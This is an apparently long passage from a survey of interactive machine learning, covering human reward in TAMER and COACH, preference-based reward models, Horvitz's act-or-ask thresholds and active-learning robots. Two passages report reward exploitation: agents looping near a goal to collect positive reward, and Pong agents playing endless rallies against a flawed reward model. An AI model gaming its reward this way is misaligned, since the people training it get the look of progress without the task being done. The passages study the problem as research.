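Tetris moves slowly enough for a trainer to judge each placement. A follow-up paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has already taken another action by the time the trainer presses a key. Knox and Stone therefore spread each reward over recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each. In Mountain Car, they divided it evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the key press.

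Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, an algorithm that learns from the programmed reward. One version was tuned to do well after three attempts and the other after twenty. The human-trained agents did better than the three-attempt version throughout. They beat the twenty-attempt version for five attempts, after which the two were about equal. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both versions of Sarsa, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-attempt version. The four trainers who were not computer scientists did at least as well as the other fifteen.

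### How people use reward

TAMER depends on trainers rewarding each action according to its value. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) had earlier found that people also use reward signals for other purposes. Eighteen participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action. Participants dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one, and could click on an object to show what the message was about. They were told that they could give feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do.

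All but one of the participants succeeded. On average, 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of their sessions, when Sophie was still doing badly, so its improvement does not explain the preference. Several said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people stopped punishing Sophie because it did not visibly react.

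Participants also used reward to suggest what Sophie should do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. There was no achievement to praise in an empty object on a shelf, so the reward must have meant "use this". The algorithm didn't take into account which object they had clicked on and applied the reward to Sophie's last action, so a hint could reinforce an irrelevant action.

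Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a companion paper also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, modified the agent to accept guidance about its next action. In a second study with human teachers, the modified agent learned significantly better on several measures. People had already been supplying useful information that the original algorithm could not use.

Unlike Cobot's users, Sophie's teachers gave more feedback as time went on. Rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, and some participants approached one reward for every action. They said they had come to see that their feedback was working. But the settings were very different. Sophie's teachers were in a short experiment that paid them $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie finished, while Cobot's users were chatting with friends over several months.

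### The agent that avoids its goal

Amershi and colleagues report that Knox and Stone confirmed the bias towards positive reward in experiments in 2012. In one task, people taught a simulated frog to find its way to water. Knox and Stone showed that the bias leads many far-sighted agents to avoid the goal they are supposed to reach. This happens in tasks that end when the agent succeeds, because a far-sighted agent adds up all its future reward, and success cuts that reward off.

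Suppose the goal is four steps ahead. A trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. Each reward has the right sign. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns 4, while one that keeps stepping forward and back earns 0.5 from each pair of steps. The second agent's total reaches 4 after 16 steps, stays above 4 from step 17 onwards, and keeps growing for as long as the trainer keeps rewarding it.

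Discounting future reward helps only if the discount is steep. With one step to go, the agent can finish and earn 1. Or it can step back, step forward again and then finish, which is worth

$$-0.5 + \gamma + \gamma^2.$$

The detour is better whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.82. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth 1.21. The trainer could prevent this loop by making the punishment for a backward step as large as the reward for a forward step, but a larger environment may have many loops with a positive total reward, and the trainer would have to foresee all of them.

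TAMER avoids the problem because it ignores future reward entirely ($\gamma = 0$). At every step it compares +1 with −0.5 and goes forward, so it reaches the goal in four steps. Designers had been building such myopic agents for some time, and according to Amershi and colleagues, the 2012 result explained why that was a good idea.

The drawback is that the trainer has to do all the planning. If the trainer in the example rewarded only reaching the goal, a myopic agent would have no reason to take any of the first three steps. And if somebody blocked the path, the agent could not work out from its record of rewarded steps that a longer route now leads to the goal, whereas an agent that knows which states are valuable could.

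In 2013 Knox and Stone published an algorithm that learned from human reward while also valuing reward in the distant future. Amershi and colleagues report that its agents coped better with changes in the environment than myopic ones and behaved more sensibly in unfamiliar states. But it needs more from its designer. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that it requires a model of the environment and special treatment of the conditions that end a task. The example shows how much those conditions can matter. If the agent treats a return to the starting point as part of one endless task, walking to the goal repeatedly earns 1 per step, while going back and forth earns only 0.25. The positive rewards then do no harm, even though the trainer has not changed them.

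### Feedback that depends on the learner

A trainer's standards can also rise. Knox and Stone suspected this from the beginning and designed TAMER to update its estimate continually so that it could follow these changes. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the agent has been behaving. They asked workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

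The dog followed preset routes rather than learning. In the first two rounds it took one of three: a bad one through the green squares, an "alright" one that avoided them but took too long, or the best one. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route. People gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if their dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been "alright" and −10.8 if it had been good. They rewarded the same step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it when it didn't. No single function $H(s,a)$ fits both responses, so human feedback is not a fixed reward function.

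MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ if the agent follows its current policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total if it takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 when the agent nearly always takes the worst, and about −1 once it nearly always takes the best. The advantage of the best action shrinks towards zero as the agent takes it more often, which fits the way Cobot's dedicated trainers stopped giving feedback.

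The virtual dog results support this account only in part. A dog that had been "alright" all along was behaving as usual, so its step had an advantage of about zero. Yet it received the harshest average response of the three, though the difference from the good dogs was not statistically significant. These workers had already watched the dog repeat the same mistake for two rounds despite their corrections, so they may have been comparing it with the behaviour they wanted as well as with its past behaviour.

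The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It does not estimate how much reward an action deserves. Feedback $f$ changes the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, and the last term is the direction of change that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence leaves it alone.

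TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer gives a small reward after a large one. Suppose a burst of key presses has trained TAMER to predict a reward of 8 for staying still and 5 for moving forward. The trainer now rewards it once, with +1, for staying still. Because +1 is less than the predicted 8, TAMER lowers its estimate for staying still, and if that estimate drops below 5, the agent starts to move. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a wheeled robot, which had correctly stayed still in front of a ball and a cylinder but drove forward after a single reward for staying still. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the agent more likely to do it again.

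They also trained the robot to perform five behaviours. It chose an action from its camera images every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that had to be built up from parts. One was to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, and by the time the robot had learned what to do at the cylinder, it had forgotten some of what it had learned about the ball. The other required a reward to reinforce a long series of earlier actions, which TAMER does not allow. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who used the teaching strategies COACH was designed for, so the experiment is more a demonstration of COACH than a fair comparison of the two.

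MacGlashan and colleagues argued that COACH converges to a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves) if the feedback matches the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Ishaan Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with such feedback. They proposed a variant, episodic COACH, and proved that it converges.

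### Learning reward from comparisons

COACH learns only while someone is giving it feedback. This is practical when training a robot takes two minutes, but an agent may need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by learning a model of the reward from a small number of human judgements and training the agent on the model's predicted rewards. Christiano, by then at OpenAI, and his colleagues cite both TAMER and COACH, but they took their basic approach from other researchers' work on learning from preferences.

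Their overseer never gives a score. They watch two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one, call it a tie or say that they cannot tell. If $\hat r$ is the current estimate of the reward function and $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the sum of the estimated rewards over clip $\sigma$, the model predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}.$$

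If the two totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since people sometimes click the wrong option even when the choice is obvious.

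Three processes run at the same time. The agent practises and adjusts its policy to earn as much predicted reward as it can, people compare clips of its behaviour, and the program adjusts $\hat r$ so that the formula fits the comparisons collected so far. Unlike TAMER, this method leaves long-term planning to the learning algorithm. The instructions told people to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there.

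Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Comparisons should also be less sensitive to the habits of Cobot's and Sophie's trainers. A person who has become more demanding may call both clips poor but still prefer the same one, and a person who likes to give praise cannot praise both.

Comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding the same number to every reward changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choice stays the same. In the example of the goal four steps away, subtracting 1 from every reward turns +1 and −0.5 into 0 and −1.5. Every comparison between clips of equal length comes out as before, but going back and forth now loses reward, so the agent heads straight for the goal. The same human preferences are therefore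 compatible with an agent that finishes its task and with one that never does. Christiano and colleagues did not run into this problem, because they had removed early endings from their tasks. They had done so for a different reason, which was that the ending of an episode can itself reveal what the task is.

They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid each task's programmed score from the agent and used it only to measure performance. Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Each robotics task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of work per task. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. For an Atari game, the contractors' time would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and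 the computing about $25.

Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons from an automatic labeller, which always preferred the clip with the higher true score, did nearly as well as agents trained on the score itself. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the automatic ones to equally efficient, except in one task where they worked better. The instructions for that task asked people to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright, and this hint helped the robot learn.

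Atari games were harder. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, even the agents trained with the automatic labeller improved a lot but didn't catch up with those trained on the score. In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. But in the racing game *Enduro*, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the programmed score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

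The method was meant for tasks with no programmed score. Using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time, Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged simulated robot to do repeated backflips and land upright. They also taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and a car in the game *Enduro* to keep level with the traffic. People can recognise these behaviours but would struggle to specify or demonstrate them. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added human demonstrations at the start of training. AI companies later made reward models based on human comparisons a standard part of training chatbots.

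### Asking every question at the start

One of the paper's smaller experiments bears directly on Shah's later argument for continuing feedback. Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons before the agent had learned anything, and agents trained on the resulting reward model did poorly. In *Pong*, a simple version of table tennis, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

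The reward model first learns from clips that show only clumsy play. As the agent improves, it reaches situations those clips did not cover, where it maximises predicted rewards that are partly wrong. Comparisons gathered during training include these new situations, so people can correct the model where the agent has started to exploit it.

The automatic labeller supplied all the answers in this test. It made no mistakes and judged by the same standard throughout, so the demonstration is cleaner than it would have been with people. Shah argues that a system needs fresh information because people's values will change. In *Pong* the goal stayed the same, but the agent still needed fresh information because its own learning had led it into new situations. The experiment therefore gives a second reason for continuing feedback, though it does not address the harder problem of following a person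 whose wishes are changing.

Christiano and colleagues normally asked people to compare clips most often at the start of training and less often as it went on. For the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained agent. They trained three reward models on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This is a form of active learning, and in some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random. Disagreement shows that the models are uncertain, but resolving it may make no difference to what the agent does. Christiano and colleagues thought it would be better to ask the questions whose answers were expected to be most valuable, and left this to future work.

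## Deciding when to act, ask or wait

Unlike the contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues, people reading their email haven't agreed to spend hours answering questions, so a program should ask them something only when the answer is quite likely to be worth the interruption. In the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction worked out a way to weigh the value of an answer against the interruption, during a dispute about whether software should take the initiative at all.

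### Control or delegation

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland doubted that software should act without a user's command. In 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at objects on the screen, change them in small, reversible steps and see each result at once. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory wanted people to delegate some of their work to software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests and act on them without waiting for a command. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from debates the two held at two conferences that year.

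Shneiderman showed how a good display helps people find patterns. One of his group's programs plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. Unexpected lines on the plot looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed groups of people arrested in drug raids on the same day. He thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye can pick up in a tenth of a second. His deeper concern was that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer for the results. He thought people could take responsibility for what a program does if they could predict and control it.

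Maes replied that computers had changed. Twenty years earlier, every file was where its user had put it, but the World Wide Web changed constantly and nobody organised it. In a 1994 article quoted in Brandeis University's course notes *Agents*, she had already complained that direct manipulation makes the user start every task and monitor every event. She also argued that people would rather not do some jobs, however good the interface. She did not want to repair her own car, and was happy to give a mechanic control over the details if the work was done well enough. Her group's Kasbah system let people delegate to software agents. A user could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9, and leave it to negotiate with buyers.

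Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms as long as they were hidden beneath a predictable interface, like the electronics that adjust a car's engine. They still disagreed partly because he mostly studied trained professionals with well-organised data, while she studied untrained people on the Web.

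An audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes said she had deliberately chosen tasks where mistakes would do little harm, because it would be very hard to make an agent that was always right. Shneiderman said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do in an emergency tend to switch it off. Neither offered a rule for deciding when a program that is often right, but sometimes annoyingly wrong, should act.

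### Mixed initiative

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave a rule for when software should act, ask or wait in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software may take the next step. Horvitz thought that designers should use automation where it would save people real effort, but should not use clever automation to patch up a bad interface.

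He listed twelve principles. Some concern when the software should step in. It should offer something that users could not get as easily by hand, and it should consider whether it might be wrong about their goals, whether they might be concentrating on something else, and whether a short question could resolve the uncertainty. Others limit the damage from a wrong guess. Users should be able to start, stop, reject and correct the automation easily, and when a guess is uncertain, the software should do less but do it correctly. The rest concern working with the same person over time. The software should be polite, remember recent exchanges and keep learning from what the user does.

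Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something or check their calendar. It used a support vector machine, a classifier that in its linear form adds up weights assigned to features of the text. Horvitz's team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

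If the probability is high enough, LookOut looks for a date and time in the message, opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment for the user to edit. For example, if someone wrote "tomorrow" in a message sent yesterday, LookOut works out that the meeting is today. When it can find only a rough period, such as "later in the week", it shows the whole week and leaves the rest to the user. At a lower probability, it asks whether the user would like an appointment, and at an even lower one, it does nothing. The user can always start LookOut by clicking an icon. If the user doesn't answer a question, it disappears after an apology. LookOut waits longer for an answer when the user is more likely to want help.

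A correct offer can still come too early. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users looked at a message before opening the scheduling tools. People spent longer on longer messages, but the relationship was S-shaped, with the time levelling off for the longest ones. LookOut bases its default delay on these recordings and can also fit a delay to an individual user.

### The threshold for acting

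Let $G$ mean that the user wants to schedule something, and let $p$ be the probability of $G$ given the evidence in the message. Horvitz assigns a utility to each of four outcomes. For instance, $u(A,\neg G)$ is the utility of acting when the user does not want it, and $u(\neg A,G)$ is the utility of failing to act when they do. The expected utility of acting is

$$p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G),$$

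and the expected utility of waiting is

$$p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G).$$

The two are equal when

$$p\,[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)] = (1-p)\,[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)].$$

The left side is the probability that the user wants help times the benefit of giving it. The right side is the probability that they do not want it times the harm done by an unwanted action. Solving for $p$ gives the threshold above which the program should act:

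$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}.$$

The threshold is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. If the harm and benefit are equal, the program should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want the action. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the program should act only if it is at least 90 per cent sure. LookOut's users could set the thresholds themselves instead of entering utilities, and in doing so they implicitly chose a ratio of harm to benefit.

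Asking a question, $D$ (for dialogue), adds a third option with two more utilities. Suppose that the six values are as follows:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 1 |

Asking is never the best choice in hindsight, because a user who wants an appointment would prefer to get it without a question, and one who doesn't would prefer to be left alone. Still, the harm from asking is always small, since it interrupts the user only briefly and the answer leads to the right action.

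If the program could only act or wait, the threshold would be 1/(1 + 0.7), or about 0.59. The same formula compares asking with waiting if the utilities of asking replace those of acting. An unwanted question does 0.3 of harm and a welcome one brings 0.5 of benefit, so asking beats waiting above 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Compared with asking, acting gains 0.2 if the user wants the appointment and loses 0.7 if they do not, so acting is better above 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The program should therefore wait below 0.375, ask between 0.375 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. Asking helps most at 0.59, where its expected utility is 0.76 and that of either acting or waiting is 0.59.

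This advantage depends on questions lowering utility only slightly. If each question lowered it by a further 0.18, asking would not be the best choice at any probability, and the program would go straight from waiting to acting.

The thresholds can rise or fall when the user is busy. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task. Suppose this lowers the utility of an unwanted action from 0 to −1 and that of an unwanted question from 0.7 to 0.4. (Horvitz uses a scale from 0 to 1, but only differences between utilities affect the result.) The program should then wait if the probability is below about 0.55, ask if it is between 0.55 and 0.875, and act if it is higher. However, a user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help. If this lowers $u(\neg A,G)$ from 0.3 to 0 and the other utilities keep their original values, the program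 should start asking at about 0.27, while the threshold for acting without asking stays at 0.78.

Learning agents of the kind Maes built already had two thresholds, "do-it" and "tell-me", that set how independently they worked, according to lecture notes from the University of Waterloo. Horvitz cites Maes's 1994 article. His contribution was to derive the thresholds from the costs and benefits to the user, which also explains why they should move when the user's situation changes.

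The rule works well only if the probability it uses is accurate. Half of LookOut's original training messages were relevant to the calendar. If only one in ten of a user's messages is relevant, and nobody corrects for the difference, LookOut's estimates will be far too high. An estimate of 0.78 means odds of 3.5 to 1 among the training messages, but only 3.5 to 9 in the user's inbox, which is a probability of 0.28. In the example above, the program would act when it should neither act nor ask.

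Continued learning can reduce this error. LookOut continues to save messages as relevant when they lead the user to open the calendar within a set time, and it retrains on a schedule that the user chooses. This asks less of the user than the correction cycle in Crayons, since the user teaches the program by working as usual. But the user's behavior is also easier to misread than a correction, because someone might open the calendar for a reason unrelated to the message. Horvitz describes how LookOut works and reports data on timing, but he does not measure how often its guesses were right or whether it saved anyone time. The paper therefore provides much better evidence that the method is coherent than that it helps users.

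### From Lumière to the Office Assistant

Horvitz's group already knew that bad guesses could cause serious problems. In 1993 it had started Lumière, a project to infer what users of Microsoft's software were trying to do and whether they needed help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early experiment in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks while an "experimental help system" gave them advice. The advice actually came from a human expert in another room, who could see the user's screen but did not know the tasks.

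The experts could often work out what people were trying to do, but they were usually uncertain and sometimes wrong. Users took bad advice seriously even though they knew that the system was experimental. They got distracted and tried out the features the advice mentioned. The expert took this as confirmation of the guess and gave more advice of the same kind, which pushed the user further off course. With practice, the experts became more cautious, offered advice in small steps and began it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x".

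This is a serious problem for any system that learns by watching people, because its suggestions change their behaviour and it may then treat the changed behaviour as evidence of what they wanted all along. There was no deception by the users or deliberate manipulation by the experts, so Shah's worry that feedback can be sincere and still wrong applies even to a spreadsheet.

The Lumière prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel replaced the expert with a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability for each possible need and revises it as it receives evidence. Suppose that one user in ten wants help at a given moment, and that people who want help are six times as likely as others to search through several menus and then pause. When the program observes this behaviour, the odds that the user wants help rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 per cent. The prototype covered about 40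 kinds of problem. It also gave less weight to older evidence, at a rate that experts set for each clue.

Lumiere opened a small window with suggestions when the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold. A "volume control" in the window let the user raise or lower that threshold. Horvitz explains on his *Lumiere Project* web page that the slider ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more" and that the window did not interrupt typing. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed.

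In January 1997 Microsoft released a descendant of Lumière as the Office Assistant, an animated character (most famously a paper clip) that came with Office 97. It covered far more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application, but its models were shallower. Horvitz and colleagues list what Microsoft left out. The Assistant kept no lasting profile of the user and did not account for their skill. It used only a few recent actions, not patterns over time, and when the user typed a question it did not use even those. Most importantly, it did not use the probability that someone wanted help to decide when to offer it, and its Bayesian inference ran only when the user asked for help.

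The unrequested tips came from a separate, fairly simple system of rules. Horvitz writes that the researchers worried this system would distract people and had hoped later versions would use their own method. He had an obvious interest in separating his research from the paper clip, but the 1998 paper, written while his group was still working with the Office division, gives the same list of omissions. Because Microsoft left Lumière's thresholds out of the Assistant, the Assistant's reputation for interrupting people is little evidence against them, and it isn't evidence for them either.

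### Questions asked in order to learn

LookOut asks a question to find out what to do next, whereas an active learning program asks for labels to improve its model. Each request for a label interrupts the person immediately, but the benefit comes later and applies to many decisions.

*Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, gives an example of how questions can help. A robot has to learn that a concept means "red". Its teacher shows it a small red circle and says that this is an instance. Seven rules fit, because the concept might require any one, any two or all three of the properties small, red and circular. The teacher then shows it a small green circle and says that this is not an instance, which leaves the four rules that require red. A large red circle, labelled as an instance, rules out the two that require a small object. A small red square, also labelled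 as an instance, rules out the one that requires a circle, so only "red" is left after four examples.

A teacher can easily waste a turn. If the remaining rules are "red" and "red circle", showing the robot a green square doesn't help it choose between them, because both exclude it. An active learner can avoid this by asking about an example that some of the remaining rules include and others exclude. If the rules split evenly, either answer eliminates half of them, so ten such questions can reduce about a thousand rules to one.

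Chao and colleagues tried this with Simon, a humanoid robot that learned concepts made of two paper shapes, such as a "snowman" with a small circle above a large one. Simon could not speak, so it asked by pointing, looking at a group of shapes and lighting its ears in the colour it was requesting. Five of the seven people who taught the questioning robot did not realise that these signals were requests, and some thought red ears meant it was angry.

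One of the two who did understand followed nearly all of Simon's suggestions and taught it all four concepts perfectly. He also stopped keeping track of what it knew, and when the questions stopped, he became suspicious and gave it examples it did not need. The other said he sometimes wanted to "disobey" the robot. With only nine participants, the pilot found no statistically significant differences, but it identified what a larger experiment should look for.

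In that experiment, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, gave Simon a voice and had 24 people each teach it four concepts. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle on top of a square, and its other properties could vary. There were 552 possible pairs of shapes. In one session Simon asked no questions, and in another it asked after every label. In a third it asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped being useful or most of the possible pairs could teach it nothing new, and in a fourth it asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

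When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 teachers managed to teach the concept exactly. Simon learned more accurately and from fewer labelled examples in all three sessions with questions. Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between constant and occasional questions, so a robot could apparently ask less often and keep most of the benefit. They caution that a harder task might have revealed a difference.

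Part of the improvement over the silent robot may have come from practice, because everyone taught the silent robot first. Each type of session also always used the same concept. The order of the three questioning sessions varied, so the comparison among them is somewhat fairer. The questions did not save time overall, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept.

Teachers preferred all three questioning robots to the silent one, but some felt bombarded by the one that asked constantly. Between the two robots that asked occasionally, two-thirds preferred the one that waited for permission. The rest liked having the robot decide because it took less effort. People answered a larger share of the constant questions than of the occasional ones, perhaps because more of the occasional questions were useless. Simon could ask for only one of the two shapes to change at a time,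 so it sometimes had to ask about a pair it already understood before it could reach one it didn't, and teachers often noticed these useless questions.

Constant questions seem to have made some people less engaged, but the measurements do not show that they left teachers with a worse grasp of what the robot knew. Amershi and colleagues report that the questions did weaken this grasp, citing participants who said that they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. But when the researchers asked teachers to estimate how accurate Simon had become, their estimates were closer to the truth in the questioning sessions than in the silent one. Teachers underestimated Simon's accuracy with questions and overestimated it without them. Overestimating is the more dangerous mistake because it leads people to stop teaching too soon.

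Amershi and colleagues mention that Guillory and Bilmes found similar annoyance with a film recommender that used active learning, not just with robots, and conclude that people are not willing to act as oracles, repeatedly telling a computer whether it is right or wrong.

Asking better questions may help more than asking fewer. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish between asking for a label, asking for a demonstration and asking about a feature, such as whether size matters. They had people play the learner, and about 82 per cent of the questions these people asked were about features, according to *Teach Your Robot Well* in Neuroscience News. In the "red" example, the robot needed three more labels after the first, but it could have asked two feature questions instead, whether size matters and whether shape does. The people who wanted to tell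 an email program why it was wrong, and not just that it was, were offering the same kind of information without being asked.

### What to show the person who answers

Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, compared the kinds of information that earlier systems had given people when requesting a label. A program could vary the amount and detail of the context, show its own prediction, display its uncertainty, or request further feedback.

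Amershi and colleagues report that, in two studies, giving people context and a prediction without its uncertainty worked best. In one study, people labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In the other, they sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged whether strangers at work were open to interruption, and the researchers checked these answers against the strangers' own.

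Hiding the uncertainty helped, which may seem odd, since people who know that a prediction is uncertain should check it more carefully. The benefit of showing a prediction must depend on how often it is right. A correct prediction reminds people of an answer they might have missed, but a wrong one may lead them to accept a mistake, as it did when the spreadsheet users followed bad advice. Rosenthal and Dey could check the labels against a person's own report, but when a program asks people about their own goals, there may be no independent answer to check against.

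### When the costs are unknown

A program can use Horvitz's formula to decide what to do once it has the utilities, but the formula gives no way to find them. LookOut used default values or let users enter their own, and few people could say whether an unwanted appointment window is twice or five times as bad as a missed one. In *Who's Asking For Help?*, Hui and Boutilier treat both a user's needs and their preferences for interaction as uncertain. A further step is to make the machine uncertain about the reward function itself. A question can then be worth asking because it reveals what the person values as well as what they want to do next.

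The method also works best when a wrong guess does little harm and is easy to undo. If LookOut opens the calendar at the wrong moment, the user closes it. In principle the formula can handle worse mistakes, since a larger harm raises the threshold. If an unwanted action had a utility of −1,000 and the other values in the table stayed the same, the program should act without asking only when the probability is above 0.9998, which allows one mistake in 5,000. The right decision would then depend on distinguishing a probability of 0.999 from one of 0.9999, which a classifier trained on 1,000 messages cannot do reliably.

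For an action like that, the program should nearly always ask first. But asking has a high utility in the table only on the assumption that the user understands the question and knows the answer. People usually know whether they want to schedule a meeting, though they may approve a harmful plan because they don't understand it. In that case asking doesn't prevent the harm, and its utility is much lower than in the table.

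## Learning a user's goal while helping with the task

LookOut had to guess whether its user wanted an appointment and then make a single decision, but an assistant on a longer task has to keep deciding how to help while it is still working out the user's goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gave a general mathematical model of this problem. Fern and colleagues had introduced the main idea, treating the user's goal as a hidden part of the situation, in a 2007 conference paper of the same title.

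### A user with a hidden goal

In their model, the user picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to find. The user and the assistant then take turns. The assistant sees the state of the task and everything the user does, but not the goal. On its turn, it can help or do nothing, and it tries to maximize the user's total reward.

Everything the user does is evidence. If $b(g)$ is the assistant's probability that the goal is $g$, and $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ is the probability that a user with that goal would take action $a$ in state $s$, then after seeing $a$ the assistant updates to

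$$b'(g) \propto b(g)\,\pi(a \mid s,g).$$

Suppose a user is equally likely to want the Taxes, Invoices or Photos folder, and the first two are inside a folder called Money. People who want Taxes or Invoices open Money 90 per cent of the time, and people who want Photos open it by mistake 10 per cent of the time. When the user opens Money, the probabilities become about 47 per cent each for Taxes and Invoices, and 5 per cent for Photos. The assistant still can't tell which folder the user wants, but offering shortcuts to Taxes and Invoices would probably help.

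The update requires a model of how people behave. Fern and colleagues start by assuming that the user is close to rational and adjust the model as they observe the user. They prove that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even with a perfect model, which means the problem is believed to have no efficient general solution. The proof uses an unusual user whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

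In a more realistic version, the assistant suggests an action at each step. It earns a bonus of 1 if the user takes the suggestion, and a bad suggestion does no harm. Fern and colleagues prove that a simple policy looking only one step ahead earns nearly as many bonuses as an assistant that knows the goal. The average shortfall is at most the entropy of the goals, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one. For eight equally likely folders the entropy is 3, so the assistant misses at most three bonuses on average, however long the task is. A wrong suggestion earns no bonus, but what the user does instead helps to narrow down the goal.

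They tested their methods on people playing two computer games and on finding folders on a computer. The assistants substantially reduced the users' work in all three tasks, and the folder assistant compared favourably with one that other researchers had designed by hand for that purpose.

### A person who can teach

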